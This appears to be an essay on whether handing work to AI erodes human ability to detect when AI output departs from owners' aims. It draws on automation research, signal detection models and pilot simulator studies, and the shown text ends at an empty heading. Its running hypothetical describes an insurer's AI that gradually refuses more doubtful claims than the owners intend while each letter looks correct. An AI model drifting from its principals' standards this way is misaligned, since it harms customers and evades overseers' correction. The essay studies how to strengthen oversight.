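# Does handing work to AI erode people's ability to judge whether it still serves their aims?

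## Two kinds of lost skill: taking over after a failure and noticing slow departures

Research on how automation affects the people whose work it takes over goes back more than seventy years, and much of it comes from aviation and industrial control rooms. Researchers have mainly worried about breakdowns, when an autopilot disconnects or a control system stops and someone who has been watching for hours suddenly has to do the job.

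AI systems now also read files, assess cases and write decisions, and this work can go wrong in another way. A system can run without a fault while its decisions gradually depart from what the people in charge of the organisation want. Because nothing breaks down, nobody is called in to take over. Someone has to notice the change before it can be corrected, and it is an open question whether people can still do that after handing over the work. Researchers have tested this ability far less than they have tested how people respond to breakdowns, so we begin with that older research.

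### Degree of automation and the lumberjack effect

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task a machine does. The degree rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the task or a larger share of any stage. The usual scheme has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, software might flag a patient's abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and finally run the pump that delivers the drug. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) uses a collision-avoidance aid for pilots to show how the machine's share can vary within a stage. When the aid only helps the pilot assess the situation, it can display all the nearby aircraft or just the most threatening one. When it helps with the decision, it can suggest climbing or turning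 left, or it can order the climb and even fly it.

The lumberjack effect is the finding that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. It is named after a saying about trees, "the higher they stand, the harder they fall." In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base this claim on their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment, counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation (from −1 to +1) between the degree of automation and each outcome.

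| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of the system's state and what it is doing. The benefit to routine work is the firmest of the four results. Only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown pointed to worse performance at higher degrees of automation, and the workload result is borderline statistically significant. The method also ignores the size of each difference, so the correlation of −0.34 measures how consistently the conditions fell into the predicted order, not how much worse anyone did.

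The costs seemed to set in when the machine went beyond analysing information and started choosing the action. Six of the experiments compared systems on either side of that line. Among them, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90, though only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown. The group's explanation draws on a known effect in memory research, that people retain what they produce themselves better than what they are given. On this account, operators who only watch a machine choose each action tend to lose the picture of the system that they would keep in mind if they were choosing.

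### Hours of exposure

In all but four of the 18 experiments the participants were students, and their only training with the automation was practice before the session. In one of these studies, described by Wickens, participants at the University of Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that made no mistakes and then did seven trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot had given the best results of the three methods until then, but it gave the worst on that trial.

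The experiments measured lost awareness of the situation more than decayed skill, because a few hours with a machine cannot wear away a skill that took years to build, and most of these participants had no such skill to lose. Wickens gives three reasons why people cope badly when automation fails. They may fail to notice that something is wrong or fail to understand what it is, and an afternoon in a laboratory can produce either problem. Or they may have relied on the machine for so long that their manual skill has degraded, like someone who has forgotten long division when the calculator breaks.

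A later experiment that Wickens reports fits this reading. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of faultless advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in the path of another. This first failure impaired performance much less among the half of participants who also had a display showing the aircraft's altitudes in profile. Most of the impairment must have come from lacking a picture of the airspace, because a display can restore that picture but could hardly restore a lost skill. Studies of airline pilots after years of automated flying come closer to measuring decayed skill.

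### The dispute over professional operators

Students doing laboratory tasks may also be a poor guide to professionals, an objection Jamieson and Skraaning raised in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They looked at the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students and found no pattern. With more automation, routine performance improved for airline pilots, did not change for air traffic controllers or one group of military personnel, and worsened for another military group. They argued that the lumberjack effect may well hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on it.

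They then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

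In their reply, Wickens and colleagues denied that this was a proper test. Their best point is that the procedure system kept working while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, and a working aid might be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show that better routine performance came with worse performance after a failure. Awareness was measured by asking operators which plant readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings of how far they had dropped out of the loop did go in the predicted direction.

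These objections weaken the 2019 result but don't establish a different one. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. It is reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect in experienced professionals, but there is little evidence for or against it.

### When nothing breaks down

Both camps were arguing about breakdowns, which have a clear beginning. People usually notice a breakdown when it happens, because the screen goes dark or the arm hits the table. Slow departures give no such signal, so someone has to compare finished work with a standard to detect them.

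An insurer's owners might want doubtful claims settled in the customer's favour. A claim is doubtful when the facts or the policy could be read either way, as when a kitchen floor has rotted and nobody can establish whether a pipe burst last week, which the policy covers, or had been dripping for years, which it does not. An AI system deciding these claims could refuse slightly more of them each month without ever going offline. Every refusal letter would cite a real clause and read well. Payouts would fall a little, and nobody in the finance department would mind.

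This insurer could need two different abilities from its staff. The first is takeover skill, the ability to do the task oneself when the automation stops or fails. If the system went down, the insurer would need people who can read the policy, assess the damage, settle on an amount and write to the customer themselves. The second is evaluative judgment of intent, the ability to tell whether work still meets the aims and standards of those it is done for. To catch the rise in refusals, the insurer would need someone who can read the file on the kitchen floor and see that the owners would have paid. "Owners" here means whoever is entitled to direct the organisation, and their standards are what they want from it, written down or not.

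A reviewer checking the file for errors could confirm that the clause exists, the dates are right and the letter is clear and polite, and still approve a refusal the owners would have hated. Judging facts, judging quality and judging whether work matches someone's intent are separate skills, and a person may be good at one and poor at another. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because few studies test the third skill.

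It also limits what the lumberjack experiments can contribute. The insurer's AI chooses the action, and the 2014 analysis found worse effects with that kind of automation. Claims staff who no longer choose may plausibly know less about the cases going through. But the experiments measured awareness of the present, such as an aircraft's altitude. Nobody asked participants whether the autopilot was steering differently than it had months earlier. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the operators of automated plants might suggest that evaluative judgment fades along with takeover skill, but that needs separate evidence.

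### Two forms of value drift

The insurer's trouble is a case of value drift, in which an organisation's conduct gradually departs from its owners' standards without anyone deciding that it should. If the owners decided to be stricter about water damage, refusals would go up, but that would not be value drift.

Drift can happen in two ways. In one, the AI departs from a standard that the staff still hold. This might happen because the supplier has updated the model, or because the system has been learning from its own past refusals. The claims staff would still pay for the kitchen floor if they saw the file, so regularly reviewing a sample of refused claims should reveal the problem.

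In the other, people's standard shifts to fit the AI's output. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, call this "value drift", a gradual change in what feels normal or acceptable as people adapt to what the technology makes easy and convincing. They attribute it to the kind of text AI produces. AI drafts the summaries, rationales and policies an organisation uses to explain itself, and a ready supply of confident reasons can change what counts as a good reason. In their examples, each step feels helpful and breaks no rule. A manager has AI draft performance feedback to avoid a hard conversation, and a sole trader slowly comes to equate good service with an instant reply.

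At the insurer, a claims handler who would have paid for the kitchen floor in January might read several hundred fluent refusals and find the refusal reasonable by December. Sampling helps much less here because the handler compares each file with a standard that has shifted along with the system, and so notices no difference.

Bate and Lloyd offer an argument and illustrations but no measurements, so their article makes this second form plausible without showing how often it occurs. They recommend that organisations periodically review AI-shaped decisions in areas such as hiring and customer communication, watch for changes in what fairness or care has come to mean, and make clear who owns the reasoning. The reviewers would then have to notice a change in themselves. Bate and Lloyd also hold that values will shift in any case and that nobody should try to freeze them. This is fair up to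 a point, since people's sense of a good decision can improve with experience, but an owner would still want to be asked about such a shift.

### How much work people can now hand over

The size of the problem depends partly on how much work AI can do in one piece. The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is often several times shorter. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so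 the best models seem to have been nearing the limit of what those tasks could measure. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that the time horizon on METR's original chart has been doubling every four months.

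Sixteen hours is two working days. A person doing the work would make many small choices in that time, few of which are visible to someone who receives it finished.

These measurements come mostly from software-related tasks, though, which differ from claims handling. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and it compares the AI with a capable person who has little background, such as a new hire. A new hire at the insurer would have to learn from colleagues that the company leans towards the customer. Models also do worse when success is harder to define. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI has improved fastest on tasks where wrong answers are easiest to catch, so people are left with the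 hardest checking.

Figures from inside a working company are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers therefore still get practice from doing much of the work themselves, but their share is shrinking quickly. In March 2026, the estimates had been 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones.

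## Whether the ability to judge can fade separately from the ability to do

A claims handler who reads the refusal about the rotted kitchen floor and sends it back does several things in quick succession. Some of them may depend on having settled claims recently and others may not, so it helps to divide evaluative judgment of intent into five parts:

- Knowing what the owners want. At this insurer, they want doubtful claims settled in the customer's favour.
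- Knowing how that applies in a hard case. If the customer smelled damp for a year and did nothing, the claim may or may not still count as doubtful.
- Noticing a departure. The handler has to see past a letter that looks correct.
- Finding the cause. The system might be misreading plumbers' reports, for instance.
- Being ready to object. Sending the letter back holds up the queue, and the system is usually right.

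People can have one part of the ability to judge without the others. A director may know exactly what the company wants but never see a refusal letter, while a junior handler may spot a bad letter but keep quiet. If only some of these parts depend on practice in doing the work, an organisation could lose those and keep the others.

### The case that judging depends on doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that industrial plant operators retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practice, will probably understand and remember little of it. An operator who moves from running the plant to only watching it therefore loses this knowledge, and a successor who has only ever watched never gains it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the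 automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect the next generation to have.

Most of this concerns taking over in an emergency, but she extended it to monitoring. In some processes the readings have to follow a set course over time, and an operator who does not know that course cannot tell whether the plant is keeping to it. She saw slow failures as a particular danger because an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

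She was more pessimistic about checking a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can follow its steps as it works, so the person monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She thought this task was impossible where a plant had installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. The insurer is in a better position because it presumably bought its system to save time and money, and a fair settlement is still whatever the owners would call fair, however well the system reads a policy.

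Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and did not measure how quickly a monitor's knowledge fades. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people recognise a correct answer with the same knowledge they would use to produce one. In one experiment they gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a grammar test, and some weeks later had the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter mark five tests that other students had taken. The top students' marks correlated at 0.66 on average with the true scores, and the bottom students' marks at 0.37.

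Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence because it changed people's skill. In it, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles, and a randomly chosen half then spent about ten minutes studying a guide to solving them. All the students then judged which of their own answers were right. Among those who had scored in the bottom quarter, students who had studied the guide judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who had not.

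So people judge better as they become more skilled. But these students had never had the skill, so the results don't show whether experts judge worse after they stop practising. The grammar test was also a test of judging. Students had to decide whether an underlined phrase was correct and, if not, choose the correct rewording, so the experiment could not compare people who write well with people who can only spot mistakes. The logic result is mildly reassuring because ten minutes of reading brought the weakest students almost level with the best, so people may need very little practice to judge a task with clear rules.

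Kruger and Dunning are better known for a different claim, that poor performers overestimate themselves because they cannot see their own mistakes. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested that explanation in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), where 151 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer. They rejected it and concluded that the overestimation is probably a statistical artefact. But weaker performers' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well, which is the finding that matters for the insurer. Dunning answered a critique of this kind in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026). He said the critics had used statistics to separate skill at a task from skill at judging it, when the two come together in real life. On either view, people who are worse at such a task are also worse at telling their good answers from bad ones.

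Dunning also said that the overlap between doing and judging has limits. In logic the two are practically the same skill, but a bad golfer can still see the ball land in the poison ivy. Deciding insurance claims seems closer to logic, because a customer whose claim is wrongly refused may give up, and then the insurer gets no sign that the decision was bad.

### Understanding that stays with people

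The closest match to the insurer's problem is a case described in Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group of programmers, group A, had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the full program text with notes, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. But in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored what the design already offered and would have wrecked its simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

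Naur's explanation was that the people who build a program hold a theory of it. They can say what each part is for, why it is the way it is, and how it should change when the world changes. He thought they could never write all of this down, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles an old one, and people can't reduce such resemblances to rules, just as they can't for faces or tunes. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and people can see that it is dead only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

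A clumsy addition and a fitting one can produce exactly the same output, so a check of the output would pass both, just as it would pass the insurer's error-free refusal letter. In Naur's case, documents also did little to help a capable and motivated team. But this is one account, told from experience, and part of it suggests that judgment can outlast the work. Group A had already finished its compiler when it reviewed group B's plans, so its members had kept their judgment for at least a while.

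Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, extends the argument to moral decisions. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire good moral judgment as they acquire a craft, by repeated practice with correction from those who already have it. Moral deskilling happens when machines take over that practice. One of her examples is an officer who must approve or reject each counter-attack that an automated cyber-defence system proposes. The officer needs expertise in making such decisions to deserve the authority to overrule the system, but if the system makes all of them, it is hard to see how the officer could have gained that expertise. She doubts that textbooks or simulators would be enough. Vallor treats the extent of deskilling as an empirical question and does not try to measure it.

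### People who judge work they have never done

If Vallor is right, much ordinary oversight should not work. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, points out that members of the US Congress oversee an army without having fought in it. If people could learn to judge how soldiers fight only by fighting, Congress would be as poorly equipped to judge as Vallor's inexperienced supervisors, and civilian control of the military would be hard to justify. Hovd thinks people bring a general moral sense to new situations and mostly need to learn the facts.

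He illustrates this with a case Vallor admires. In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between US troops and fleeing villagers to stop the massacre at My Lai. Hovd traces Thompson's response largely to the scouts, the church and a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. This plausibly explains how Thompson knew the killing was wrong, but he noticed it because he was flying over the village. Congress, too, depends on other people to bring it the cases it should worry about. Hovd's argument is therefore stronger on how people know what is right than on how they notice departures from it.

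The insurer's owners are another example. Most of them have probably never assessed a leak, yet what they want is the standard for judging the work. It would be odd to say that they no longer understood that standard because they don't handle claims.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can judge a practice from close up without being able to perform it. They use the term "interactional expertise" for a command of a field's language and reasoning gained through long conversation with its practitioners. Collins acquired it among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their physics. A claims director who has spent ten years arguing with handlers about difficult files might judge a refusal very well and still be unable to settle a claim alone.

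This kind of expertise, though, requires practitioners to talk to. If the AI settles every claim, the director can keep talking to former handlers for some years, but the director's successor will have nobody. Collins and Evans give good reason to think that one person can judge the work without doing it, but it does not follow that an organisation can keep its judgment when nobody in it does the work.

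Hovd would be less worried about this than Naur. He sees little problem with knowledge moving from individuals into an institution's structures and technology, provided the institution as a whole still has it. Naur's group B received such a transfer on paper, but it wasn't enough.

### Which parts need practice

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) think people use "judgment" to mean two things, a distinction that could settle part of this dispute. One is preference-setting, or specifying goals and how much each outcome is worth. The other is verification competence, the skill of checking whether an output is correct or good. They call preference-setting "not obviously erodible" by handing work to AI, but expect verification competence to erode without practice.

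The division fits the arguments so far quite well. Knowing what the owners want is a matter of preference, and an owner can know this fully without ever having settled a claim. Noticing a departure from what they want is a matter of verification, where skill does seem to help. But Margondai and colleagues give little evidence for the division. They assert the part about preferences in one sentence. For the part about verification, they rely on their own review of research on lost skills, which they describe as contested. The same review cites two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

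The division is harder to maintain in hard cases. Suppose the owners have said only that doubtful claims should be decided in the customer's favour. One claim comes from a landlord who lets forty flats and never inspects them, and another from a family whose last two claims were also for leaks. The owners may have no view on either until they read the file. If people form some of their preferences only by deciding cases, they won't form those preferences when an AI decides every case. Nobody would then have a standard for checking the AI's decisions, even though no existing standard had eroded.

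Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give a philosophical reason to expect that the ability to judge can fade separately from the ability to do. They argue that people with good judgment mostly see what a situation calls for through trained intuition and experience, and fall back on rules only in exceptional cases. They add that nobody could write this ability down as rules, because developers would probably have built it into machines already. That argument is weak, since machine learning systems learn a great deal that nobody wrote down. Their description of how people judge may still be right, and some evidence suggests that people who grade AI outputs settle their criteria partly while grading.

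If that is how it works, people need to practise deciding but don't need to do the whole job. An owner who regularly read difficult files and said what should happen would go on forming preferences without ever calling a plumber or writing to a customer, as long as they decided before seeing the AI's answer. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) suggest in *AI as Part of Self* that people who work closely with an AI may take its preferences and ways of reasoning into their picture of themselves. This would be a route to the second form of value drift, in which people's own standard shifts, and even plain preferences could change. The position paper does not measure how often this happens.

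Finding the cause of a departure seems to be the part that most needs close experience. Naur described a system of some 200,000 lines of code for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage and relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text. Other groups with complete documentation regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers solved easily. With a modern AI system, practice in the underlying work only partly helps people find the cause. An experienced handler could work out that the system goes wrong whenever a plumber writes "long-standing", but might never learn why. Wood and Rebera stress that even the developers of such systems often cannot see how an input leads to an output.

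To be ready to object, a handler needs enough time and a manager who does not punish delays, as well as skill. Practice may also help, because people who know they can do a job are more willing to overrule whoever is doing it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Three ways to miss a departure

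A reviewer who approves a refusal that the owners would have hated may have lost the ability to tell good decisions from bad, or may still have that ability but have become more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two explanations.

Suppose each file gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the decision is, on some internal scale. Impressions vary even among equally good decisions. Let the impressions from acceptable work follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the impressions from departures follow the same curve moved up by a distance *d*. This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell departures from acceptable work. The reviewer objects whenever an impression exceeds some level *c*, the decision criterion, which is how bad something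 must look before they object. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

share of departures caught = 1 − Φ(c − d)

share of good work wrongly flagged = 1 − Φ(c)

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1. The criterion is one standard deviation above the mean for acceptable work. In a bell curve, 16% of cases lie above that point, so the reviewer wrongly flags 16% of acceptable work. The criterion is also one standard deviation below the mean for departures, so the reviewer catches 84% of them.

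If sensitivity falls to 1, the mean for departures drops to 1, which equals the criterion, so the reviewer catches only half of them. The distribution for acceptable work hasn't changed, so the reviewer still wrongly flags 16% of it. If sensitivity instead stays at 2 and the criterion rises to 2, the criterion again equals the mean for departures. The reviewer again catches half of them, but wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable work.

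| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Criterion | Departures caught | Good work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Less able to tell | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| More reluctant to object | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |

Someone who counted only missed departures could not tell the last two reviewers apart. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the files and measuring how many the reviewers find. This is a good idea, but it gives only the first of the two percentages, so the insurer would also have to check how often reviewers object to sound decisions. The difference between the two reviewers matters because more training in claims might help the one who is less able to tell good decisions from bad, but would do little for the one who has stopped objecting. A busy department would probably be pleased with the second reviewer, because if 900 of every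 1,000 refusals are sound, needless objections fall from more than 140 to about 20.

The arguments that judging depends on doing are mostly about sensitivity, but lost practice might also raise the criterion. In the experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, weaker performers were less confident in their answers. A handler who felt unsure might accept the AI's work instead of overruling it. But the experiment measured people's confidence in their own solutions to puzzles, and we can only guess whether the finding applies to overruling a machine.

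A third reason reviewers may miss a departure is that they never look at it. If the reviewer in the top row of the table opens one file in ten, chosen at random, they catch about 8% of all departures, even though they are as able and willing to object as before. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, and that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even great skill would do little to help the supervisors of automated weapons, whom Vallor expected to have dozens or hundreds of machines to watch and sometimes a fraction of a second to use their veto.

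### A reference point that moves

A reviewer whose skill hasn't faded can also look carefully but compare the work with the wrong thing. Their reference point might be the original standard, for example, or last month's output. A small calculation shows how much the choice of reference point can matter.

Suppose the share of doubtful claims that the insurer's AI refuses rises by 1 percentage point a month, and a reviewer raises the alarm when the share is more than 5 points above what seems normal. If "normal" stays at the level before the drift began, the gap is 5 points in month 5 and 6 points in month 6, when the reviewer raises the alarm.

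Now suppose the reviewer's sense of normal adapts. After each monthly check it moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the current level, which leaves (1 − a) of the gap. The next month's drift then adds 1 point:

next month's gap = (1 − a) × this month's gap + 1

If the gap is 1 in month 1, it is (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a in month *n*. The (1 − a)ⁿ term shrinks towards zero as the months pass, so the gap levels off at 1/a. The reviewer's sense of normal then moves by a × 1/a = 1 point a month, as fast as the refusals.

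| Month | Gap with a fixed reference | Gap with a = 0.1 | Gap with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

With a = 0.1, the gap grows towards 10 points and passes 5 in month 7, so the reviewer raises the alarm only a month late. With a = 0.25, the gap levels off at 4 and the reviewer never raises the alarm. After two years, the share of doubtful claims the insurer refuses has risen by 24 points, but the reviewer sees a difference of about 4. At a = 0.2, the gap approaches 5 without exceeding it, so the reviewer raises the alarm only if a is below 0.2.

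Whether a reviewer notices the drift also depends on its speed. If refusals rise by *r* points a month, the gap levels off at *r/a*. The reviewer with *a* = 0.25 would catch a rise of 2 points a month in month 4, but would never catch a rise of 1.25 points a month or less. Because such reviewers are good at catching sudden changes, it is easy to assume they would catch slow ones too.

This reviewer would not feel any less strict, since the 5-point rule has never changed. But measured from the original level, the change needed to trigger an objection has grown by about 20 points in two years. Asking the reviewer would not reveal this, but the insurer could easily find it by keeping the original figure and comparing each month with it. A refusal rate is easy to record, but it is much harder to record a sense of when to give a claim for a rotted floor the benefit of the doubt.

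All of this is only an illustration. The calculation uses invented values of *a*, ignores ordinary monthly variation, and assumes that a person's sense of normal moves by a constant fraction, which may not be true. Experiments on gradual change would need to test whether people's reference points move like this at all. The answer may also depend on practice, because a handler who still decides some claims without seeing the AI's answer can compare it with their own recent decisions, while one who only reads refusals can compare each refusal only with earlier ones.

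## Simulator tests of pilots after years of automation

Airline pilots are useful for studying what happens to judgment without practice, because most of them learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation that flew for them. In a simulator test led by NASA, pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires than with handling the aircraft. The usual worry is about handling, and *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization found many pilots deficient in basic hand-flying and too reliant on automated systems.

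### Taking the automation away in layers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route that the crew enters before departure. In the simulator, they flew into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. A working 747 pilot in the other seat did any task they delegated but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

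At first the autopilot moved the controls. Next, the pilots moved them by following a flight director, a display that works out and shows the necessary movements. Finally, they flew from the basic instruments, with neither aid. The flight computer supplied the route throughout. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without either aid, though 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and kept the flight director on.

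| Errors on arrival (out of 48 assignments of each kind) | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 10 knots off speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| More than 300 feet off altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

These differences were not statistically significant, and pilots who practised more did no better. Pilots also made few errors on the approach to the runway, but they made more on the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. There, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other, though the paper's text and table differ on which condition had the higher figure. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying and instrument scanning were largely intact, if a little rusty. With so few pilots, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate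 loss of skill.

### Navigating without the flight computer

The pilots then had to navigate by ground-based radio beacons, which all 16 had trained thoroughly to do but had not practised recently. The flight computer starts each new leg of the route automatically, whereas a pilot using beacons has to track the aircraft's position and reset the equipment along the way.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
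| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors. The pilots could still work the radio equipment, but most of the serious errors came from failing to check where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then never descended to it. Some lapses appear twice in the table, because the four pilots who did not set the final approach course also missed the point for abandoning the landing.

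Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, which people keep once they have learned them well, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. On this view, people who hand over a job could keep the part that looks most like skill and lose the part they need to judge whether it is going well.

### Three instrument failures

Casner and colleagues also tested whether the pilots could recognise a fault, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI decisions has to do. Without telling the pilots, they switched off the system that normally warns of instrument failures. They then made the pilot's own altimeter lag, skewed the pilot's heading indicator, and blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading in the cockpit. In the first two failures, other instruments still read correctly.

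| What pilots did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer looked for confirmation or worked out the cause. Of the five parts of evaluative judgment, these pilots therefore seem to have kept more of their ability to notice a departure than to find its cause. The gap was widest for the heading indicator, where 15 pilots spoke up but only nine identified the fault. The cross-checking figures may be slightly low, since the researchers counted only spoken comments and visible head turns, and more pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault than visibly checked another altimeter.

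Pilots got into trouble even when they noticed a fault. Twelve followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, including all five who had not cross-checked. In the airspeed failure, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls as a warning. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had four to 13.

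Other alarms may also have contributed to the high rates of noticing. The altimeter error eventually set off an altitude alert, and the airspeed error set off the stick shaker. Casner and colleagues do not report whether pilots spoke up before or after these alarms. They also do not report how often pilots suspected a fault when there was none, so we cannot separate the pilots' ability to detect faults from their readiness to report them. People in a simulator probably expect trouble and are quick to mention it.

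Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments during their airline's recurrent training, and they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training covers a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for others.

### Mind wandering

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% when they used the basic instruments. The pilots spent some of the time that automation freed on unrelated thoughts, although that time is meant for following the progress of the flight.

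Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, and differences in mind wandering accounted for about 31% of the variation in those errors. These pilots also triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, with a correlation of 0.76, or about 58% of the variation. Mind wandering was not significantly related to hand-flying errors.

Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on may lose these skills through disuse, while pilots who keep following it may retain them. If so, attentive watching would count as practice, which would be encouraging for anyone supervising an AI. But a pilot who was distracted in the simulator might have navigated badly without having lost any skill. Distraction explains the airspeed failure results less well, since the researchers measured mind wandering over the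 rest of the session, but some pilots may simply be both less attentive and worse in emergencies. The correlations are also imprecise. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the one around 0.76 from about 0.4 to 0.9.

### Forgetting after time away

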